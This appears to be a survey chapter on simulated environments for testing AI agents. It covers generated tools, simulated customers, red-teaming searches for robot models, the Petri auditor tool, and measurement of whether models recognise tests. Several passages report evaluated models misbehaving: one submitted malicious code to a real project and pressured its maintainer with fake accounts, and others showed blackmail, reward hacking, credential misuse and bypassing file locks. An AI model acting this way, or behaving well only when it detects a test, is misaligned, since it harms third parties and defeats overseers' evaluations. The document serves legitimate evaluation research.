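In a hand-coded environment such as AgentDojo or τ-bench, people write the database and the tools as ordinary programs, so the same call on the same data always gives the same result. A programmer can check a simulated tool by making the same calls to the real system and comparing the answers. The copy can be exact because the real tool is also software, and a coding agent can even work with a real file system on an isolated machine. The drawback is the labour of writing every tool and filling every database.

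*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ProEvolve, which changes a working online shop step by step. It represents the shop as a graph, in which the nodes are data fields and the links are tools that lead from one field to another. A language model proposes a change, such as adding payment by instalments, adding a shortcut between two fields or removing a tool. ProEvolve edits the graph and writes the matching code and tests. From one shop with 51 tools, ProEvolve produced 200 versions with 384 different tools between them.

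The code passed 90.8 per cent of its tests, and the tests exposed no fault in the tools in 96.0 per cent of the shop versions. In a smaller set of airline versions, they exposed no fault in 86.7 per cent, probably 13 of the 15 versions that ProEvolve had changed. About half of the failed tests were themselves wrong. These checks show that the code matches the graph, but not that the shop resembles a real one. The same system wrote both the code and the tests, and another language model rated realism at 4.76 out of 5.

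Generated code runs as repeatably as code written by a person, so a tester can compare versions of a simulated environment. GPT-5 completed 77 per cent of task steps in the versions with added shortcuts, but only 45 per cent in those from which ProEvolve had removed tools. Each version has its own tasks, so some of that drop may come from harder tasks.

The easiest way to simulate a tool is to use a language model instead of a program. The model reads the agent's call and a description of the tool, then makes up a plausible result.

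| | Hand-coded | Written by a model | Improvised by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces a tool result | A person's program | A model's program | A model, afresh at each call |
| Same call on the same data | Same result | Same result | Result may differ |
| What it rests on | The programmer's knowledge of the real tool | The model's idea of such a tool, fixed in code | The model's idea of such a tool, and the conversation so far |
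| Cost of adding a tool | Hours of programming | A model run and some checks | A short description |
| Typical error | The wrong expected answer for a task | A mistake that the code and its tests share | A result that contradicts an earlier one |

### ToolEmu and what followed it

ToolEmu introduced improvised tools to agent testing in 2023. It had 144 test cases, and its developers needed about 15 minutes to do in the emulator what took about 8 hours in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a real system. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged 68.8 per cent of the failures could have happened outside the emulator, and that even the safest agent failed 23.9 per cent of the time. If the same share of that agent's failures were realistic, its rate of realistic failures would be about 16 per cent.

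A tester with 144 cases can read every failure and discard the unrealistic ones. An automated search makes the emulator's unrealistic results a bigger problem because it can build new tests on them, as it can on a judge model's mistakes.

Since then many developers have moved to environments that a model writes as code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys this work. EnvScaler produced 191 environments, using one agent to probe unusual cases and another to inspect how the data changed. A second project built more than 1,000, each backed by a database so that a program can check the data before and after every tool call. A third made over 45,000 from public code repositories. Each project checks correctness in its own way, and none of these checks carries over to other kinds of environment. The survey finds no shared standard for what makes a generated environment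 correct.

Other developers also use a model to predict each result, but train it specifically for this task. One team trained a model on 1.06 million recorded sequences of actions on the web. In simple text games, trained models predict the next state correctly about 99 per cent of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, a run of 50 steps would be free of errors only about 60 per cent of the time.

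Li, Wang and colleagues recommend using code to simulate the parts of a test that follow fixed rules, such as a booking system, and a model to simulate the open-ended parts, such as the contents of a stranger's email. Improvised tools also remain common in tests by auditor models, because these models invent the scenario as they go, which leaves no time to program it.

### Testing the simulator instead of the agent

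*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can simulate tools. It took 400 tool calls from 167 programmed environments and ran the real code to get the right answers. The model under test received the full data as it stood before the call, the call itself and the tool's code. It had to predict the message the tool would return and every change to the data.

Suppose an agent pays 40 euros from a wallet that holds 100. The simulator might predict the message "Payment successful" and three changes to the data: a new balance of 60, a new entry in the payment history and a new date of last use. A program applies the predicted changes to the old data and compares the result with what the real tool produced. If any field is wrong, the whole prediction counts as wrong.

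Seven models took the test with their reasoning modes off, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

| What the call should do | Samples | Data right, worst model | Data right, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, or succeed without changing anything | 100 | 99% | 100% |
| Make 1 or 2 changes | 50 | 22% | 50% |
| Make 3 to 6 changes | 200 | 8.5% | 17.5% |
| Make 7 to 12 changes | 50 | 4% | 28% |

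The models were almost perfect on calls that changed nothing and poor on calls that changed something. They often left out side effects, such as a new entry in the payment history, and for some calls that should have made five or more changes they listed none. Six of the seven models did slightly better on calls with 7 to 12 changes than on calls with 3 to 6. Many of the larger updates they got right repeat one simple change across many records, which is easier than changing several unrelated fields.

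The models predicted messages much more accurately than data. On calls that changed something, GPT-5.4 predicted the exact message 75.7 per cent of the time and the right data 22.7 per cent. When four of the models made a wrong prediction on a call with three or more changes, they still gave exactly the right message 50 to 64 per cent of the time. An agent could not notice such an error when it happened. If the wallet reports a successful payment but still holds 100 euros, the agent may later read the balance, conclude that the payment failed and pay again. The trace then shows a double payment, and a tester would blame the agent. In effect the simulator has injected a fault, like the airline change that was never stored, but this time no one has recorded it.

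The test is stricter than real use because it counts an unpredictable timestamp as an error, although a slightly wrong time would rarely matter to an agent. But it is easier in another way, because an improvising simulator usually has neither the tool's code nor a complete list of the data, and must infer the current state from the conversation. A tester who had the code could run it instead of simulating the tool. Liu and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to tools without code, so the 10 to 23 per cent range for calls that change something shouldn't be read as the accuracy of emulators like ToolEmu.

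They also trained a small model with four billion parameters on 6,230 examples of such predictions. It got the data right in 45.3 per cent of all samples, against 42.3 per cent for the best of the seven large models. Training helped with calls that made up to four changes, but on calls that made more, the small model did about as badly as the large ones.

One remedy is to let a program keep the data and use a model only for free text. τ-bench does roughly this with a coded database and a model that plays the customer, so the data is exact but the customer is still simulated.

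### Simulated customers and real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how well language models imitate human users. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task, and gave 31 language models the same role. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, and both the people and the models rated it afterwards.

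Their User-Sim Index averages six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: communication style, the way customers give information, how they ask for and offer clarification, and how they react to errors. Each behaviour score averages several measurements. If a habit has frequency M among simulated users and H among people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 15.3 per cent of people's messages and 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's were polite by a word-based measure, which gives a score of 47.6. Short messages made up 29.0 per cent of people's turns and 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 6.7.

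The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty, found the gap between the two rates in each group, and took the weighted average. The sixth compares ratings of the agent. The table gives both scores as closeness to people, so higher is better in every row. The column for people shows how closely separate groups of people agreed with each other.

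| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 30.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 62.0 |

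DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating a customer. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model from 2024, scored 74.7, while GPT-5 scored 72.4. UserLM-8B, a model trained specifically to imitate users, did worse than most general models and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators being more cooperative and polite. A person might open with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", leaving the agent to find out which Sarah and which order. A simulated customer tends to give the full name, email address, order number and date in its first message. When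 the agent makes a mistake, people complain, while simulated customers politely suggest another approach.

That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate it. People playing a role from written instructions may also forget a condition or accept a different solution, and τ-bench then records a failure because the final database doesn't match the expected one. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. They also considered 33 per cent of the official successes to be failures or only partly successful. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from models following the script more exactly than people do.

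The direction of the error matters more to a tester than its exact size. An agent that fails with a patient, well-organised simulated customer will probably also fail with a real one. But if a search finds no failures with such simulated customers, the agent may never have had to deal with a vague request.

### Searching for realistic customers

Telling a model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably work. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

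*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) replaces the hand-written prompt with an evolutionary search. The search evolves a short program that writes personas, which are extra instructions for the simulated customer. A persona changes how customers talk but not what they want, so τ-bench's checks on the final database still apply. In each round, the simulated customers talk to an agent, and the search scores the program on two measures:

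1. Human-likeness. The search describes each conversation with 19 numbers, such as words per message and how early the customer gives an order number. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations estimates the probability that the customer is a person.
2. Coverage. The search measures the distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, and from each simulated one to the nearest real one. The score is high when the personas together span the range of real customers without straying outside it.

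Coverage helps stop the search from settling on a single convincing type or finding odd behaviour that happens to fool the classifier. A language model then reads the best and worst conversations, comments on them and edits the program for the next round.

The initial program listed general traits such as terseness and scepticism. Successful later versions contained concrete instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. On retail tasks, average human-likeness rose from 0.11 with the ordinary simulator to 0.78, compared with 0.95 for real customers. Coverage rose from 0.05 to 0.60, almost matching that of a group of real people.

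Since the search had optimised those numbers, a test with human judges is better evidence. Sixteen people read 87 conversations without knowing who had played the customer. They judged the evolved customers to be human 80.4 per cent of the time, real customers 80.0 per cent of the time and the ordinary simulator 46.5 per cent of the time. However, a simulated customer can sound human and still be easier or harder to serve than a real one. Comparing the agent's success rates with evolved and real customers, similar to the comparison Zhou and colleagues made, would address that more directly.

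A live experiment tested whether the evolved simulated customers are useful for training. The researchers trained one agent on conversations with ordinary simulated customers and another on a mixture that included evolved ones. In 239 chats with 36 people, the first agent completed 29.5 per cent of tasks and the second 36.4 per cent. The paper reports this as a relative improvement of 23 per cent. The absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points, which chance alone could produce if the chats were split evenly. A task-by-task comparison suggests a larger effect, with the odds of success roughly doubled. Unwanted actions also fell, from 18.6 to 10.2 per cent of chats.

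For falsification, the main attraction is that the search gives a tester a realistic range for customer behavior. A tester who makes simulated customers steadily ruder will eventually make most agents fail, but only with customers ruder than any the agents would meet. Real conversations can set the limits, and a search could then look for failures within them. The method requires collecting those conversations first, however. Its retail and airline personas relied on 495 conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected, all from people playing a part.

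### Robots that take instructions in words

Language-driven robots are a useful comparison because their models read ordinary language but act in a world that obeys physics. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate", and outputs movements of a robot arm. A tester can keep the instruction fixed and change the scene, which a physics simulator describes in numbers, so the original form of falsification applies with few changes.

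Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, presented a search called Q-DEG. It varies 25 numbers, which set the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, the camera's angle, and the colours of the table and of reflections. "Quality diversity" means that the search looks for many different bad scenes instead of the single worst one. It repeats these steps:

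1. Draw eight scenes from a bell-shaped distribution, initially centred on the standard scene.
2. Repair scenes that no longer fit the instruction. If the bowl has ended up far from the plate, move the objects as little as possible until the bowl is next to it again.
3. Run the robot four times in each scene and record the failure rate. If all four runs fail, set the score to zero.
4. Read the model's internal values at the start of the runs and reduce them to two numbers. These place the scene in one cell of a 100-by-100 grid.
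5. Compare the failure rate with the cell's threshold, raise the threshold slightly if the rate was higher, and shift the distribution towards scenes that beat their thresholds.

The threshold stops the search from returning to the same weakness. Suppose a scene fails three times out of four and lands in an empty cell, where the threshold is 0. The scene scores 0.75, and the threshold rises by a tenth of the difference, to 0.075. A second scene with the same failure rate in that cell scores 0.675, and later ones score even less. Eventually they score below 0.5, which is the score of a scene that fails only half the time but lands in an empty cell. The failure rate thus acts like a falsification score, and the grid acts like coverage in a fuzzer.

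Q-DEG gives zero to scenes that fail all four runs. This is an easy way to exclude impossible tasks, but it also discards some real failures, including any that are completely reliable. Even a scene with a true failure rate of one half has a 1 in 16 chance of being discarded.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random variation around the standard scene and a search that maximises failures but ignores variety. Each method had 3,200 runs, enough for 800 scenes. The table gives three models' percentage success rates on the standard tasks and on a held-out subset of the difficult scenes each method found.

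| Scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| From random variation | 29.2 | 56.3 | 77.4 |
| From the failure-only search | 27.9 | 45.8 | 55.0 |
| From Q-DEG | 54.8 | 47.2 | 38.0 |

For π0.5, the success rate falls from 98.4 to 38.0 per cent, the result most favourable to Q-DEG. With π0-FAST, a less robust model, Q-DEG's scenes were easier than those from random variation. Q-DEG's advantage in variety was more consistent, since the pictures of its scenes differed more from one another with all three models.

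Choosing the 25 numbers evenly from their full permitted ranges worked badly. Most of the resulting scenes were so strange that the robot always failed, and for π0-FAST, none produced both successes and failures.

Zhao and colleagues then retrained each model on its own successful runs in the difficult scenes. The success rate of π0.5 on the held-out Q-DEG scenes rose from 38.0 to 81.8 per cent, while its rate on the standard tasks slipped to 95.6 per cent. They repeated the procedure for a real robot arm, training each model in simulation and then giving it 20 attempts at each of two tasks. The arm trained with Q-DEG went to the correct bowl more consistently, whereas the others often went to the same wrong spot. The real-world trial covered only two tasks, but most simulated tests of language-model agents are checked against reality even less.

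*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler input space: one of seven objects, its orientation, and its position within a rectangle on the table. A model trained on the results so far predicts which scenes will cause the robot to fail. One version of the method picks the candidate scene with the highest value of αp + (1 − α)d, where p is the predicted probability of failure and d is the scaled distance from the nearest scene already tested. The weight α starts near zero and rises to 0.85, so the search explores first and later concentrates on likely failures. The success rate of the robot model GR00T N1.6 fell from 64.4 to 34.7 per cent.

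### One robot model in two simulators

Numerical inputs also let a tester describe where failures begin. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, ran an arm with a fixed program through 20,000 simulated attempts to pick up and place an object. Half of the attempts covered the whole range of conditions, and the other half concentrated on conditions where the arm succeeded 30 to 70 per cent of the time. Kim then fitted a formula for the friction at which an object of mass m, in kilograms, gives the arm an even chance:

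μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43, and a 1 kg object needs about 0.82. (The paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match its formula.) An engineer could weigh real objects, measure their friction and test the prediction. No one can yet write a comparable formula for how impatient a customer must be to make an agent skip a confirmation.

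But a simulator built on physics can still give misleading results. Kim trained GR00T N1.6 on a standard set of table-top tasks and tested it in two simulators. The model succeeded 97.65 per cent of the time in MuJoCo, which supplies the physics for those tasks, but failed all 68 industrial scenarios in Isaac Sim, each time by missing the object. A fixed program completed all 68, so the tasks were possible.

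Kim calls this a gap between simulators and at one point describes the conditions as otherwise identical. But the paper later lists differences in the objects, materials, layout and cameras, as well as in the physics and rendering. The experiment therefore can't show that physics caused the failure. The model might not recognise the objects in differently rendered images.

The connection between the model and Isaac Sim could also be faulty. GR00T uses a front camera and a wrist camera, but Kim's description of the Isaac Sim set-up mentions only one. The software also has to convert the model's outputs into movements of the right size, and it could be doing this incorrectly. Six other model versions also scored exactly zero, even in the ordinary scenarios, as one would expect if the connection was faulty. The fixed program's success doesn't rule out a faulty connection if, as seems likely,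 the program received the objects' positions directly and didn't need the images.

The experiment also doesn't show which simulator is closer to a real factory, because Kim didn't test the model on a real arm. The score of 97.65 per cent may be too high, the score of zero may be too low, or both may be wrong. Kim would not have found the problem by running the model in only one simulator, and recommends that developers use several. Doing so can expose results that depend on one simulator's peculiarities, but simulators could still agree because they share a mistake.

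Agent testers can often check whether a simulated failure is real more easily than roboticists can. If an agent pays a bill twice in a simulated bank, a tester can replay the scenario against the bank's own test system and see whether it happens again. Testers can check individual failures this way, but not the thousands of runs in which nothing went wrong. For those, Zhou and colleagues suggest testing broadly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents rank the same. Testing with people also avoids a problem that robots don't have, that an agent may recognise a simulation and behave differently because of it.

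## Auditor models as adaptive search, and agents that recognise a test

An auditor model is a language model that tests another model by making up a scenario, playing the user and the tools, and adapting to what the tested model does. In falsification terms, it is both the search algorithm and the simulator. It also supplies part of the specification, because it interprets loose instructions such as "see whether the agent hides its mistakes" in each scenario. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is a leading example.

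### Petri's loop

A Petri audit starts from a seed instruction. A fuzzer's seed is an input to mutate, but a Petri seed is a short brief, in ordinary language, about what to investigate. Suppose the brief is to find out whether an agent that pays bills will hide an error from its user. The audit might go like this:

1. The auditor plans a scenario and writes the standing instructions of the tested model, which Petri calls the target. They might say that the target handles payments for a bakery.
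2. The auditor invents tools, such as one for bank transfers, by writing their names and descriptions.
3. It writes the user's messages. When the target calls a tool, the auditor also writes the result, which might show that a payment went out twice.
4. It reads the target's response and decides what to do next. If the target admits the double payment at once, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another branch, perhaps one in which the baker has threatened to replace the agent after its next mistake.
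5. When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it.

Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, gives a default limit of 30 turns and lists 38 dimensions for the judge to score, such as "concerning" and "eval_awareness". The judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and writes a reason that cites particular messages. Researchers then read the transcripts with the worst scores.

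Petri therefore has a search, a simulator and a score, but unlike in a falsification tool, the score doesn't guide the search. The judge gives its scores only after the audit, so the auditor relies on its own reading of the target's replies. These replies have an advantage over a number, because the target often explains in a refusal what made it suspicious or unwilling, and the auditor can change exactly that. Rolling back is also easy, since the bank is imaginary and there is no real payment to undo.

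Petri has no formal requirement. What counts as "concerning" depends on the judge model's interpretation, which can be wrong. The auditor can write any text, so there is no way to say what share of the possible inputs it has tried, and no guarantee of coverage. Anthropic acknowledges that the 111 seeds in the first release were too few to explore many edge cases, and that the abilities of current models as auditors limit the tests. A Petri audit that finds nothing concerning is weaker evidence than the ARCH competitors' failure to break the steam condenser's requirement, because the competitors could at least state which inputs they had been free to choose and what would have counted as a failure.

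### From the first release to Meridian Labs

The first release included results for 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but Anthropic noted that the model's frequent speculation about being tested made the comparison harder to interpret.

In an Anthropic study of whistleblowing, the auditor gave each target a routine job at a fictional company, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and put evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some targets tried to report it to outsiders. Anthropic then removed one element of the scenario at a time. Removing the instruction to act independently had the largest effect, cutting GPT-5's average score from about 0.25 to under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some targets tried to report even harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets, so they may have been responding to a familiar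 kind of story more than to any harm. Comparing versions of a scenario helps a developer more than the first alarming transcript does, because it shows which conditions affect the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) followed in January, adding 70 seeds and trying to make targets less likely to suspect a test. A classifier checked each of the auditor's actions before the target saw it and sent it back for rewriting if it looked implausible. Researchers also rewrote the old seeds to give the auditor more background, so that it had less to invent. On Claude models, the two measures together reduced the judges' scores for test awareness by a median of 47.3 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for the classifier alone and 21.7 per cent for the rewritten seeds alone.

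The researchers had moved opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material, and as a side effect some targets failed to notice them. Several models therefore showed less unprompted initiative, which a tester could easily mistake for better behaviour.

Anthropic released version 3 of Petri in May 2026 and passed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted other companies and governments to see the results as neutral, which is harder when a developer controls a tool that ranks its own models against competitors'. Version 3 lets users modify the auditor and the target separately and connects Petri to Bloom, a tool for studying one behaviour in depth. An add-on called Dish makes tests of coding agents more realistic.

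### Two kinds of suspicion

A braking controller computes brake pressure from wheel speeds and pedal position. It responds the same way to the same numbers whether they come from a simulator or the road, so engineers don't need to consider whether it can detect a simulation. A language-model agent reads the whole situation, including any signs of a test, and those signs can affect its behaviour.

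*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from simulation awareness. A model has evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that someone is testing it. The most important case here is when it suspects that the test is about its conduct. A model has simulation awareness when it recognises or suspects that something in its surroundings is not real, such as the tool results, websites or people. Either can occur without the other. A coding agent may know that it is working on copies of files without supposing that anyone is assessing its behaviour, and an agent could suspect that its employer is testing it with real money.

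| | What the agent believes | Likely effect | Measured rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Someone is checking its conduct | It behaves more carefully | Too low |
| Simulation awareness | Nobody can be hurt | It does things it would otherwise avoid | Too high |

Some measurements combine the two beliefs into a single rate of evaluation awareness, even though they probably bias the result in opposite directions. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, count remarks about a "simulated environment" or a "sandbox" as evaluation awareness.

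Current models are good at spotting tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts from real use. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In every commercial family, newer models did better than older ones. However, an agent that can spot a test when asked may still never consider the question while it works.

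### An agent that was wrong about the simulation

The work by Järviniemi and colleagues began with an accident in July 2026. Their employer, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. The model also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and referred to the people it was attacking as "personas".

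Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the people were simulated. They restarted the task from just before the attack, with imitation tools, and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more edits, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly when asked directly whether an attack would cause harm, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. A mistaken belief can't fully explain this behaviour, and the researchers think Mythos 5 was partly reasoning its way to a conclusion that let it finish the task.

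They then used Petri to run 100 invented hacking exercises on eight models, again with simulated tools. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the share in which its reasoning stated that the tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Called tool results fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
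| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent may overstate how often it would act this way with real targets, since it usually said that the tool results were fake. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models may be underestimates, since these models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising this kind of test.

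They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. That seems right, because models sometimes say the same thing in real use, and in July Mythos 5 did so and was wrong. There is no similar reason to trust a good result from a model that suspected a test.

### Measuring realism with pairs of transcripts

Counting the runs in which a model writes that it may be in a test gives only a lower bound on how often it suspects one, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Asking a model to rate how realistic a transcript looks can produce false positives. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, sometimes confidently labels real coding sessions as tests.

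*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by comparison instead. A judge model reads one audit transcript and one transcript from real use, then picks which is the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong transcript. If audits looked exactly like real sessions, the rate would be about 50 per cent.

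They applied this to reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task as intended. In each of five scenarios, a coding agent had to fix a bug but could not pass one of the tests honestly, and the user had forbidden it to change the tests. The average win rate was 4.6 per cent with ordinary Petri and 32.8 per cent when the auditor could consult a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Even with the library, the judge was still right about two-thirds of the time.

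The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly for the target, Sonnet 4.5. It rose slightly for the older Sonnet 3.7, within wide error bars. This is mildly reassuring about earlier, less realistic audits, but it doesn't show that awareness of being tested is harmless. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is, or isn't, being tested, and these audits may never have made it that certain.

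A more realistic environment can't make an implausible scenario believable. In another scenario, the target learned that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent this. Adding the library left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the seed in more detail raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the library to the new seed raised it only to 19.3 per cent. Researchers call this suspicion task-driven rather than environment-driven. Sonnet 4.5 judged even real harmful requests to be less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. An auditor looking for rare, serious failures has to create unusual situations, so it can remove only part of this suspicion.

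### Critique refinement and deployment scaffolds

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, published two further methods in September. The first, critique refinement, spends more computing time on each of the auditor's actions:

1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
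2. A separate copy of the target model criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target picks the more realistic of the old and new versions. This happens twice for each draft.
3. The four surviving versions compete in a knockout tournament, with a copy of the target choosing the winner of each pair. The audit continues with the overall winner.

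The method is itself a search that uses the target's own judgement of what looks real as its score. Each model also judged its own audits for the win rates in the table, so the rows aren't directly comparable, and a low win rate may mean only that the model is hard to fool. The last column shows the change in the average "concerning" score, which measures misbehaviour.

| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Misbehaviour |
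|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The second method is Dish, the add-on for Petri 3.0. It runs the target inside a real harness, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the messages between the harness and the model. In earlier methods, the auditor imitated a coding agent's surroundings. On coding scenarios, Dish raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9 to 21 per cent and GPT-5.5's from 0.1 to 3 per cent. Three other models gained one or two percentage points, which could be chance. Combining the methods gave the highest rate for every target, though GPT-5.5's was still only 9 per cent.

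Critique refinement tends to move an audit away from its purpose, because the easiest way to make a test look real is to stop testing anything unusual. This happened most with GPT-5.5, which took the seed's goal into account in about 9 per cent of its critiques, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. The method also lets the target influence its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of a model exploiting this, but did not investigate it in depth.

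Instead of using critique refinement, a tester could spend the same money on longer audits with more branches. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried this on three targets, raising the limit from 30 turns to 235. The worst branch of each long audit showed more misbehaviour than critique refinement did, but was much less realistic. More branches are therefore better for finding as many failures as possible, while critique refinement is better for a tester who worries that the target is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

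### Starting from a real session

An auditor can avoid inventing most of a scenario by continuing a real session. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) used 100 coding sessions from a public dataset. A language model found a natural place to cut each session. The auditor continued from there, playing the user and the tools for at most three exchanges, while the target played the coding agent. The judges of behaviour scored only what the target did after the cut.

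The study looked for overeagerness, meaning actions beyond what the user authorised. In one scenario, the agent's own credential fails and a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. In another, the file the agent has to edit is locked. In the third, the user only asks questions, and the agent should change nothing.

Lim and Neo compared a sample of 90 continuation audits, which start from real sessions, with separate real sessions. The audits had a realism win rate of 0.42, close to the 0.43 for the sessions they started from. Audits that Petri built from scratch for the same scenarios scored 0.29. Across all 900 continuation audits, no target stated that it was being tested, and only five seemed unsure.

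The near-equality of 0.42 and 0.43 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge compared whole transcripts, and much of each audit transcript was the real session before the cut. The source session accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the audits' win rates, so the part that the auditor wrote may have had little effect on the judge's choices. Comparing only the last few turns would be a harder test. The low rate of voiced suspicion is better evidence, because the target had to respond to the auditor's turns.

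In the audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro misused the colleague's credential most often, GPT-5.6 Terra most often got around the locked file, and Kimi K3 most often treated questions as instructions. The credential ranking rests on few cases, since each model used the credential in only 1 to 6 of 100 audits. The models differed more clearly when Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against bypassing file protections. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped bypassing them completely, but Kimi K3 continued.

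### Whether less awareness means more misbehaviour

If models behave well because they recognise tests, making tests more realistic should reveal more misbehaviour. Some results fit this prediction. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) mentions an experiment in which suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of evaluation awareness raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 per cent in a scenario where it could blackmail someone. In *ANCHOR* (2026), an auditing system for coding agents, adding tools for realism raised a combined score for harm and risk from 82.1 to 85.9. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that voiced suspicion also refused more and got inflated safety scores.

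Other results don't fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less under critique refinement, and reward hacking hardly changed in Kissane and colleagues' experiment. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Gram, a Petri-style system for Gemini agents, whose developers found that more realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage almost to zero. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports earlier work in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested shifted behaviour in different directions in different models. It also cites a finding that adding or removing remarks expressing suspicion in open-weight models' reasoning has at most a small effect on their answers.

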